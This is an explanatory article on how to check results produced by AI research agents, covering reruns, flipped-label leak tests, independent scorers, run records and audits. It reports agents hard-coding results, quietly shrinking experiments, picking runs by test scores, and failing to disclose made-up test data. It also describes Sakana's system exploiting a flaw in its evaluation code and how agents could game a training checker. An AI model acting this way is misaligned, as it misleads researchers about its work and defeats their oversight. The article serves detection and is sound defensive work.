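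The method judge also makes mistakes. In a test, it accepted 3 of 30 copying scripts and rejected 2 of 60 sound ones. It cannot run code, and it once mistook a file that the script had just created for a stored result. A checker could settle such cases by removing the finished results before the run and seeing whether the script can still create them. The checker would have to search thoroughly, since Artisan and the other agents in the study found finished numbers in result files, notebooks and the paper's own text.

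### Smaller training runs and missing components

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 long runs in which agents reproduced machine learning methods. Its system, ABE-Ralph, executed 93% of the runs successfully, but that did not mean the agents had followed the original methods. Some agents silently used less data or less training. Others replaced a component that had failed to learn with a lookup table or a function that already held the answer.

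If a paper's results come from a shortened training run, a rerun repeats the short training and gives the same number. Scaling down an experiment can also make a good method look bad. Yu and colleagues describe agents that tested a method at a scale too small for its advantage to appear and concluded that it did not work. A rerun at the same scale would reproduce that negative result.

These changes often start as repairs. If a program runs out of memory, an agent may shrink its images from 256 × 256 to 64 × 64 pixels, which leaves a sixteenth of the pixels. ABE-Ralph forbids this repair. To save memory without changing the images, it lets the agent process fewer of them at a time and combine the results before each update of the model.

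To enforce such rules, ABE-Ralph lists the required components, data, training settings and metrics before the experiment begins. It then applies three checks, and a run must pass all of them. The numerical check requires

$$\operatorname{sign}(m_t-m_b)=\operatorname{sign}(m_t^*-m_b^*) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|m_t-m_t^*|}{|m_t^*|}\le\varepsilon$$

Here $m_t$ is the new result for the method, $m_b$ is the new result for the baseline, the starred values are from the original paper, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. The first condition requires the same method to win in the rerun as in the paper. Suppose a paper reports 85.3% for its method and 84.3% for the baseline, and the reruns give 84.5% and 84.9%. The method's new score is within 1% of the reported one, but the baseline now wins, so the check fails.

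The second check compares the meaning of the code and logs with the paper's claims, to catch results that reach the target through hard-coded values. The third maps which functions in the code call which others and compares this map with one for the original algorithm. If an agent has replaced a neural network module with an empty stand-in, the maps don't match.

This comparison works best when a trusted version of the algorithm exists. When an agent proposes a new method, a checker has only the paper's description to compare with the code. A component can also appear in the right place with random, untrained weights. A checker may be able to detect this from the training logs or by running the experiment again without the component. If the score barely changes, the component probably does not explain the claimed improvement.

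### Wrong calculations that run without errors

The best agent in *PRBench*, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the papers' methods but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. Many of the mistakes that Qiu and colleagues describe did not stop the program. In one task, the agent left out a step that reorders the data before a Fourier transform, which converts frequencies into a signal over time. This moved a laser pulse by 500 femtoseconds, and the part of the signal the task asked for was practically zero.

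Another agent had to calculate the structure of atomic nuclei. It replaced the full equations, in which the particles and the forces on them affect each other, with a simpler model that kept the forces fixed. Its total binding energies and sizes for the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but its energies for individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the allowed error was 0.5 million.

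A rerun would repeat both errors. To catch them, someone has to write the calculation again independently and compare the results, as physicists did for every task in the benchmark. A second expert then checked their work.

Evidence from early 2026 suggests that agents can't yet replace these experts. Codex's overall score was 34%, and no agent scored above 90% on all four of the benchmark's measures in any task. If an agent's new version didn't match a paper, the error would often be in the new version.

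A less demanding option is to run the code on a simple case with a known answer. Qiu and colleagues found that agents rarely did this. The case has to test the quantity the paper makes a claim about. In the nuclear example, checking only the size of the nucleus would have missed the error.

### Leaked test data

When test data leak into training or tuning, the score is too high in the original run and in every rerun. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* describes a way to test for such leaks.

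In a 2025 study, researchers gave two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist-v2, an invented task of classifying sequences of colored shapes. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a model that had learned the true rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a higher score would mean that the labels had leaked or that the system had used other test data.

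Neither system trained on the test labels in any of its 20 runs. But the AI Scientist-v2 exceeded the limit of 70% in five runs, scoring 97% or more in four of them. In those five runs it had tested its models on part of the supplied data or on data it had made up, and its papers did not always say so. Agent Laboratory slightly exceeded the limit once, after using only part of the data. In another run it made up a dataset but scored only 66%, so the change could not have been detected from the score alone. The papers from these two Agent Laboratory runs did not disclose what the system had done.

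To use this method on a finished paper, a checker has to flip the labels and then retrain the model. If the program leaks test labels into training, the new model can learn the flipped labels and beat the limit. Flipping the labels after training, as in the test for typed-in scores, would not reveal the leak.

The method can miss small leaks. An agent that uses the test set to choose a seed or a setting may gain only a point or two and stay well below the limit. A better check for such cases is a test set that the agent has never seen, ideally one that someone else holds until the work is finished.

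Logs and code also help detect leaks. The table shows the results of the study's detection test for each kind of fault. Half of the projects contained the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
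| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |

Accuracy improved most for data leaks. However, the two systems had not leaked any data, so the researchers created examples by hand, mixing test data into the training data and changing the logs to match. Real leaks may be harder to find. The false-alarm rates are also high, from 22% to 42%.

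### The best of many runs

Even if no test data reach the model, an agent can use the test scores to decide which result to report. To measure this, the same researchers took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects. In the first condition, the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. In the second, the researchers reversed the test scores, so that this experiment had the worst one. Each system chose among the five experiments ten times per project in both conditions.

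| System | Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best by training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst by training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Best by training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Worst by training and validation | 0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist-v2 picked the worst experiment almost half the time once that experiment had the highest test score. A system that ignored the test scores would have made about the same choices both times. The models behind both systems are old, but any agent that sees test scores while choosing what to report could do the same.

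This selection raises the reported score even when all the runs use the same method. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten about 1.54, and the best of twenty about 1.87. In the earlier example, where the mean accuracy was 85.3% and the standard deviation was 0.265 points, the best of ten runs would average about 85.7%. A rerun with the same seed could return exactly that number. If the rerun used new seeds, the paper would still pass, because 85.7 is inside the ten-run prediction interval of 84.7 to 85.9.

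The effect is easier to detect across several datasets. Suppose the agent reports the best of ten runs on each of ten datasets, all with the same spread. Its reported average will be about 0.41 points too high. If a checker runs the method once on each dataset with a new seed, the standard deviation of the new average is only about 0.08 points, so the difference would stand out even though each dataset looks fine separately. The agents in the InnovationEval case study selected results this way, and only a record of every run can show how many they tried.

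Selecting the best run can also lead researchers to pursue the wrong idea. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) compares ways of choosing among research ideas when an agent implements each idea several times. In one comparison across 18 tasks, choosing by the average of five runs gave a gain equivalent to 0.64 points of accuracy, choosing by a single run gave 0.67, and choosing by the best of five gave 0.50. The differences are small, but choosing by the best of five also came last in the study's other two comparisons.

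High scores may be a reason for suspicion. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, found that the highest-scoring runs broke the task's rules disproportionately often. It recommends checking runs before ranking them, because otherwise the top-ranked run is likely to be invalid.

### A faulty scoring program

All of these checks use a program that calculates the score, and that program can be wrong too. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrites machine learning operations as CUDA kernels, which are small programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana claimed that the new kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code.

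Outside users who tested the kernels soon found problems. One measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check. A longer copy of the statement, on the wiki page *AI CUDA Engineer*, credits an outside reader with finding the problem. Sakana wrote that it had since strengthened the evaluation code and was revising its paper.

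A rerun of the kernels with the original scoring program could have skipped the same test. Still, repeating the measurements did provide a clue. Kowatek quotes Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, who pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with "wildly different results".

A separate scoring program gives stronger evidence, especially if the code being tested cannot read or change it. For a kernel, this program would create new inputs, calculate the right answers with trusted code, compare the outputs and do its own timing. The person who writes it can also test it against known exploits. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that writes its own scoring programs and replays 18 to 24 known exploits against each one. A program that passes this test may still be vulnerable to a new exploit.

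One of that agent's projects also shows how thorough a scoring program may need to be. The agent tried to design a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts any list of a certain length in order. The smallest known network for 31 items used 180 comparisons. The agent found one with 179 that sorted all but one of the about 2.1 billion possible lists of zeros and ones. A scoring program that tested one million of those lists at random would have had a more than 99.9% chance of missing the failure and accepting the network as a new record. The agent correctly reported that it had not beaten the old one.

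Hidden tests are another common safeguard, but they improved detection only slightly in *EvilGenie* (Gabor and Lynch, 2025), a benchmark of agents that cheat on programming tasks. A language model that judged the agents' work caught the clear cases well. Hidden data may be more useful in machine learning, where a model can be fitted too closely to a known test set even when no line of code looks suspicious.

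### Testing what a finding means

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network works by studying its internal parts. They may claim, for example, that a small group of components, called a circuit, carries out a particular task. A rerun can confirm the measurements made on the circuit, but the explanation could still be wrong.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI checker for this field. The checker first compares the research plan, code and conclusions with each other, then repeats the experiment. Finally, it tests whether the finding also holds for new inputs, a different model or a related task.

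The agent that repeats the experiment is not allowed to read the original report, so it can't steer its work toward the published result. Artisan, by contrast, learns which numbers in its table already match and keeps revising the script until the rest do. In one case, it added a statistical correction that the paper used but the supplied code applied too late. That fix was right, but an agent working toward a known answer could also make a wrong change that happens to produce the same numbers.

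In a project about how a language model forms acronyms, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for the circuit it had found. MechEvalAgent reran the experiment three times and got 0.72 each time. Although the new result was better, the difference led to the discovery that the original work had calculated the correlation on only some of the examples. In another project, the code meant to check whether the examples were valid only checked whether they appeared in a list.

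Bai and colleagues tested the checker, MechEvalAgent, on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. Human experts found 87 failures in these projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and reported 51 more. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the items on their checklist. Agreement averaged about 45% for versions that could not run the code, including one that could read all of it.

The experts were members of the research team, and only one examined each project. The checker also ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which catches more problems but raises more false alarms. The experts rated the checker's reports above 4.7 out of 5, so many of the 51 additional failures are probably real, but they rated reports from only one run.

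A finding that fails on a new model may still be true. If the paper makes a claim about one model, the failure only limits how widely the finding applies, but it contradicts a paper that presents the finding as general.

### Why a rerun is still worth doing

Despite all these gaps, the AutoSOTA results suggest that a checker is better off rerunning the code than only reading it. Rerunning the code would have flagged 63 repositories, whereas a perfect static check would have flagged only 28. For some of the 63, the run was blocked and the results may have been sound, but the completed runs that did not confirm the metrics still outnumber the 28.

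Reruns also find ordinary mistakes that earlier reviewers have missed. All 23 papers in the Artisan study had passed a review of their code and data at a major conference, but Baek and Pradel found 20 tables, in 13 of the papers, that disagreed with the supplied files. In nine cases, the released files differed from those used for the paper. Five tables contained copying errors, four had rounding errors, and two disagreed because the files themselves were faulty. One paper gave 1.15 where the correct value was 0.15. Baek and Pradel reported 16 errors to the researchers responsible, who confirmed 14 of them.

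Artisan took an average of 48 minutes and cost $0.45 in model calls per table. The study left out experiments that needed graphics processors or more than eight hours, so these figures don't cover large training runs, which would cost far more. A person also had to decide whether each mismatch was a real error and whether the fault was in the paper or the files.

Most of the stronger tests, such as trying fresh seeds, flipped labels or new test data, also need working code. Once the code runs, scoring a saved model again with flipped labels may take only a few more minutes.

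## What records must an experiment leave behind?

A checker needs an experiment's code, data and settings to repeat it, and even papers with public code often lack some of these. Of the 28 papers with public code in *FactReview*, 11 had missing resources, 9 had problems with the software environment and 7 crashed while running, with some overlap. An agent could avoid many of these failures with little effort, because a program can automatically save the necessary information from the computer while the experiment runs.

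### What a checker needs

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Code version | Shows whether the number came from the submitted code or from an earlier draft |
| Exact command, with its options and starting folder | Saves the checker from guessing which script to run |
| Random seeds | Let the checker repeat the original run or deliberately choose new seeds |
| Environment: library versions, hardware, environment variables | Helps separate a fault in the code from a change in the software |
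| Data fingerprints | Show whether the rerun uses the same data |
| Checkpoints | Allow a new test of the trained model without new training |
| Raw outputs | Let the checker recompute a metric and see what happened in the original run |
| List of all runs, including failed and discarded ones | Reveals selective reporting |
| Link from each number to its source file | Exposes misattribution without a search through thousands of values |

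A fingerprint, also called a hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. If one character in the file changes, so does the fingerprint. In the PSNR case, a fingerprint of the original checkpoint would have shown immediately that the HTML page was a different file.

Raw outputs can help show why a rerun gives a different result. One paper in *FactReview* describes a program that creates 3D city scenes from text. It reports a score of 368.72 on FID, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, but two reruns gave 392.46 and 390.18. Neither the reference images nor the evaluation settings explained the gap. With the images from the original run, a checker could compute the score again. A score near 368.72 would mean that the new images differ from the old ones, while a score near 391 would suggest that the gap came from the scoring.

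Values from the middle of a run can be just as useful. In a test of whether a user's text controls the textures in these scenes, both runs produced textures, but the program had sent the renderer identical descriptions both times. A checker that saw only the finished images could easily have missed this.

### A record for one table cell

Suppose a paper gives an accuracy of 85.3% for a new method, the average of the three runs in the earlier example. The record for that cell could look like this:

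| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place in the paper | Main results table, row "new method", column "accuracy" |
| Reported value | 85.3%, the average of three runs, rounded to one decimal place |
| Source | `results/new_method.json`, field `test_accuracy`: 85.1, 85.6, 85.2 |
| Code version | Git commit `4f2a9c1`, with no later edits |
| Command | `python train.py --config new_method.yaml --seed 1`, repeated with seeds 2 and 3 |
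| Environment | Python 3.12, one H100, saved list of library versions and environment variables |
| Data | Test set of 10,000 images, fingerprint starting with `9b1e07` |
| Checkpoints | One file per seed, each with its fingerprint |
| Raw output | Full log of each run and the model's answer for every test image |
| All runs | Seven: the three above, one crash, and three with a higher learning rate (84.6, 84.9, 84.4) |
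| Expected rerun | About 2.5 hours per seed, with a score within 1.3 points of 85.3 |

Checking the number against the logs only requires opening the JSON file and averaging three values. The list of runs also shows that the agent tried two learning rates and chose the better one, which the paper should mention.

Numbers from the same run share most of their eleven fields, so those fields need only one entry per run. A paper with 48 numbers from 12 runs needs 12 run descriptions and 48 short links. A program can write nearly all of this when each run starts and ends.

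### Logs outside the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its records can make them agree with its paper, even if they are fingerprinted. Luo points out that someone who controls the code, data and records can change a result, compute new fingerprints and produce a false but internally consistent history.

A separate program, called a runner, should execute the experiments. The agent gives the runner its code and a command. The runner saves a copy of the code, executes it, and writes the output to a folder that the agent can read but not change. It also records every run it starts, so the agent can't leave out the ones that went badly. The PaperBench harness by Starace and colleagues is a simple runner.

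*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that applies a similar idea during the work. Its agent runs code through a controlled function that captures the printed output. Ordinary code, not a language model, then checks that the experiment loaded the dataset from disk and that every reported number appears in the captured output. If the agent reports statistical tests, the correction for multiple testing must count every test it attempted, including the ones it dropped. With a Bonferroni correction, for example, 20 attempted tests would lower the threshold for significance from 5% to 0.25%, even if the agent reported only two.

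The number check tests only whether a value appears somewhere in the output, so Li and colleagues go too far when they write that it can "mathematically guarantee" that results are traceable. Most of the unsupported numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied would pass it. A later check compares the paper's claims with the recorded analyses and may catch some of these errors. The evaluation of OmniScientist graded the finished papers, so it doesn't show how many wrong numbers either check stopped.

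The program that runs an experiment's script can't stop the script from printing a result that was written into the code instead of computed. The checker has to read the code to find out, so the log must identify the exact version that produced the result.

An outside party can sign the fingerprints when a run ends, so that any later change to the files would show. Luo notes that signatures can't repair a badly designed study, and that they mean little if the signer is working with the person whose results are under review.

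### How often developers release these records

Few developers publish enough to support such a check. *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, found that developers had released code for 20 of 24 research systems (83%). Only 9 systems (38%) came with seeds or execution traces, which record what happened during a run. The survey counted systems that had either one, so the share with both may be lower.

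These figures cover public releases, and some developers may keep better records privately. The sample is also small, and five of the systems come from neighboring fields such as chemistry.

Detailed records have a precedent in automated science. The survey cites the Robot Scientist, a laboratory system for yeast genetics described in 2004, which logged its hypotheses and their origins in a machine-readable form. Language-model agents produce much more varied work, but logging it is easier than in a laboratory because they run entirely on computers.

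### XScientist's packages

Luo designed XScientist to save a project's history along with its paper. The history is a graph of experiment attempts, including failed and abandoned ones. The agent corrects an entry by adding a new one that points to the original. XScientist can export a run as a folder that others can inspect, rerun or continue.

In the basic format, a valid folder needs only a manifest and the graph. Code, metrics, logs and environment details are optional, so a valid folder may lack what a checker needs to rerun the experiment. Stricter versions of the format require more.

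To test the system, Luo trained two simple models on ten different splits of a small public dataset about breast cancer. All 20 resulting packages passed a local rerun, with scores that matched almost exactly. Luo then made six damaged copies of each package, each with one planted fault, and applied four kinds of check:

| Check | Faults it caught, in all 20 copies |
|---|---|
| Format | Wrong data type |
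| Structure | Wrong data type, loop in the graph, link to a missing step, missing code |
| Fingerprints | Changed code, changed metric, missing code |
| Rerun | Changed metric, missing code |
| All four together | All six |

No check rejected an undamaged package. The rerun missed the changed code because the change was an extra print statement, which did not affect the score. In this test, the structure and fingerprint checks caught every damaged package without the rerun.

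Ordinary Git also caught all six faults, as did a fingerprint of the whole folder. These simpler tools compared the records with an undamaged copy, while XScientist relied on the fingerprints inside each package. But XScientist's reports explain the problem, such as a step that links to itself, while the simpler tools only list the changed files. The planted faults were all damaged records, so the test doesn't show whether XScientist would detect a flawed experiment. Reruns of large neural networks would also be much harder to match than reruns of these small models.

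### Validation contracts in XCIENTIST

XCIENTIST, an unrelated system with a similar name, sets requirements before each stage of the experiments. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls these requirements validation contracts. A contract states the inputs, the permitted operations, the files the stage must produce and the tests those files must pass. One agent does the work and another inspects the files, so the first agent can't finish a stage just by writing that it is done. The code must also let the system turn off each component of the method to test what it contributes.

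The researchers measured what they call claim drift, a mismatch between a claim and the sources, code or experiments that should support it. In an early version of one XCIENTIST project, the agent was supposed to add a correction to an existing traffic forecasting model, but it replaced the model instead. If the paper had still described the result as a correction, the claim would have drifted.

In an audit of three research tasks, XCIENTIST's rate of claim drift was between 3.6% and 16.7%, depending on the task and the type of evidence. The rates for three other systems ranged from 10% to 100%. But the audit counted unverifiable claims as drift. Adding up the published counts separates them from confirmed mismatches:

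| System | Records audited | Mismatch confirmed at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatch confirmed after second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 0.8% | 7.2% | 1.1% |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 0.9% | 50.5% | 8.1% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 5.4% | 58.6% | 14.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 122 | 5.7% | 41.8% | 18.9% |

At first, XCIENTIST had about the same rate of confirmed mismatches as EvoScientist and far fewer unverifiable claims. GPT-6 Astra then reviewed all the unverifiable claims again, with web access and more evidence. Most were supported, but 34 of the 172 from the other systems conflicted with the evidence, compared with 1 of 26 from XCIENTIST. Missing or hard-to-find records had therefore hidden some errors.

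Human reviewers also checked 20 selected verdicts and changed six, all to "supported". In five of the six, they had found run records that the automated audit lacked. Wang and colleagues audited each system's own claims, which differed in number and content, so the systems' rates are not directly comparable. They also did not test XCIENTIST without its contracts, so the contracts may not be the reason for its lower rates.

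### Evidence chains in ScientistOne

Meng and colleagues specify the evidence needed for each of four kinds of claim. A number must be traceable to recorded output, a description of the method to code that implements it, and a citation to a real publication that supports the statement. A conclusion, such as "outperforms the baseline", must follow from other claims that have their own evidence.

The ScientistOne system tags the numbers and other factual claims in its early draft. Once a program has checked the tags, a language model looks for contradictions, exaggerated claims and unfair comparisons. After writing the full paper, the system compares the claims with their sources again, because rewording can introduce errors. It then removes the tags from the final LaTeX file, so an outside checker would need the tagged draft as well.

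The researchers also audited 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems including their own. The papers covered five computer systems tasks with fixed scoring programs, which make reruns easier. For one system, only 42% of papers passed the score check. Among the four other systems, the code matched the described method in 20% to 80% of papers, depending on the system, and up to 21% of references did not exist.

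None of ScientistOne's 337 references were invented. It passed the score check in all 12 papers, and its code matched the method in 14 of 15. Its true pass rate for scores could be as low as about 74%, because the check covered only 12 papers. The method check was lenient, since a paper failed only if it described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code.

All these results come from the systems' own developers, who also chose what to measure, so tests by independent groups could give different results. The same is true of *EviGraph* (2026), which describes a system that inspects and repairs the links between claims and evidence during the research. The paper reports the highest overall score, 86.45%, on the ARC-Bench-ML benchmark.

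Complete records also don't show that an experiment was sound. Every fingerprint and link could be correct even if test data had leaked into training. In one XCIENTIST project, a memory system's F1-score rose from 0.306 to 0.391, but tests of the system with some components removed were missing, so the records support the overall gain but don't show which changes produced it.

Good records do make such problems easier for a person to find. The volunteers who reviewed FARS papers for Tang and colleagues had access to the files, and they found numbers without a source and mismatches between code and paper.

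### A conference that asked the authors

Researchers often know things about their experiments that their files don't show. For STAI-X 2026, a machine learning conference, Dong and colleagues asked the researchers behind 36 accepted papers to fill in a checklist before an AI agent examined their code. The checklist includes an execution table with one row for each figure or table of results. In each row, the researchers name the script and command, describe the expected output and its tolerance, and estimate the running time. They also state whether the data are available and whether the submitted files can reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all.

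In a made-up example from the study, a paper lists root mean squared errors of 0.80 and 0.60 for two models, with a tolerance of 0.001. The agent runs the authors' command and gets 0.64 and 0.36, which are the squares of the reported values. A human reviewer approves the agent's question to the authors, who find that their script left out the square root. They correct the script, and a new run gives 0.80 and 0.60.

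In the real audit, the agent had up to 30 minutes for each of 133 results (74 figures and 59 tables). A second agent reviewed the findings and decided whether the authors needed to do anything. People compared the regenerated figures with the originals and approved each request before the authors received it. The conference would not publish a paper in its proceedings while a request remained open.

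The agent got output for 48 results, but three of these still needed action because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper. Of all 133 results, 68 required too many resources to reproduce in full, though some of these gave output from a smaller run. In six of the 68, the agent still found code or data problems that the authors needed to address. After human review, ten author teams received a total of 20 requests. Fourteen requests concerned missing code, and nine of those were for a single paper. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their papers.

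The reviewers eventually closed all 20 requests, but not every result had been reproduced. The agent ran the code successfully for nine requests, and for six it only confirmed that the authors had supplied the missing code. It recommended keeping the other five open, but people closed two of them after their own review and three after the authors explained further.

Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of these ten papers three times with the completed checklists and three times with blank ones, to see how the checklist affected the agent. Out of 39 results, the agent flagged 22, 25 and 21 for the authors to act on with the completed checklists, and 28, 29 and 27 with the blank ones. Many of the extra flags were probably unnecessary, because the authors had already explained why a result could not be fully reproduced.

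But a checklist can also make the agent miss an error. One team wrote in its checklist that a table should be built from saved results, and the agent did so in all three audits with the checklist, without rerunning the experiments. In an audit with a blank checklist, the agent examined the code that generated the data and found that its threshold differed from the one in the paper. The risk is greater when an AI agent writes both the paper and the checklist, since it may repeat the same mistake in both. A checker should use the checklist to find the code, then examine some of the steps the checklist omits.

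### Failure rates as a training reward

Chen and colleagues suggest using FabScore's failure rates as a reward when training research agents. In such training, a program scores the agent's work, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If the program checks only the report's text, it can reward fabrication. For instance, the heredity report in the study by Fei and colleagues received full marks, and training on that score would have encouraged the agent to fabricate more. A reward that depends on the code and logs could penalize the same report.

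Training against a checker works best when the checker can't accept a wrong answer. *Autonomous Research Agents* gives the example of formal mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step is valid. FabScore doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a paper has 48 claims, ten of them wrong, and the checker catches five of the errors. An agent could learn to avoid only those five, and the measured failure rate would fall from 10% to zero while five claims were still wrong.

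The agent could also lower its failure rate without reporting more accurately, either by reporting fewer numbers or by deleting the script behind a doubtful one. FabScore never labels a claim fabricated just because code is missing, so deleting the script would turn a failure into an unverifiable claim. False accusations would also teach the agent to avoid sound experiments that are hard for the checker to follow.

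Developers can block the most obvious of these shortcuts by counting unverifiable claims as failures, as PaperBench does, and by setting the list of required results before the agent starts. They can also take the logs from a runner that the agent doesn't control. The reward would then probably be better than one based on the text alone, but an agent may still find an unexpected weakness, as Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer did.

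Developers should keep a second checker out of training and have people examine a random sample of papers. If the failure rate falls under the checker used in training but not in these other tests, the agent has learned to satisfy that checker instead of reporting its results accurately.
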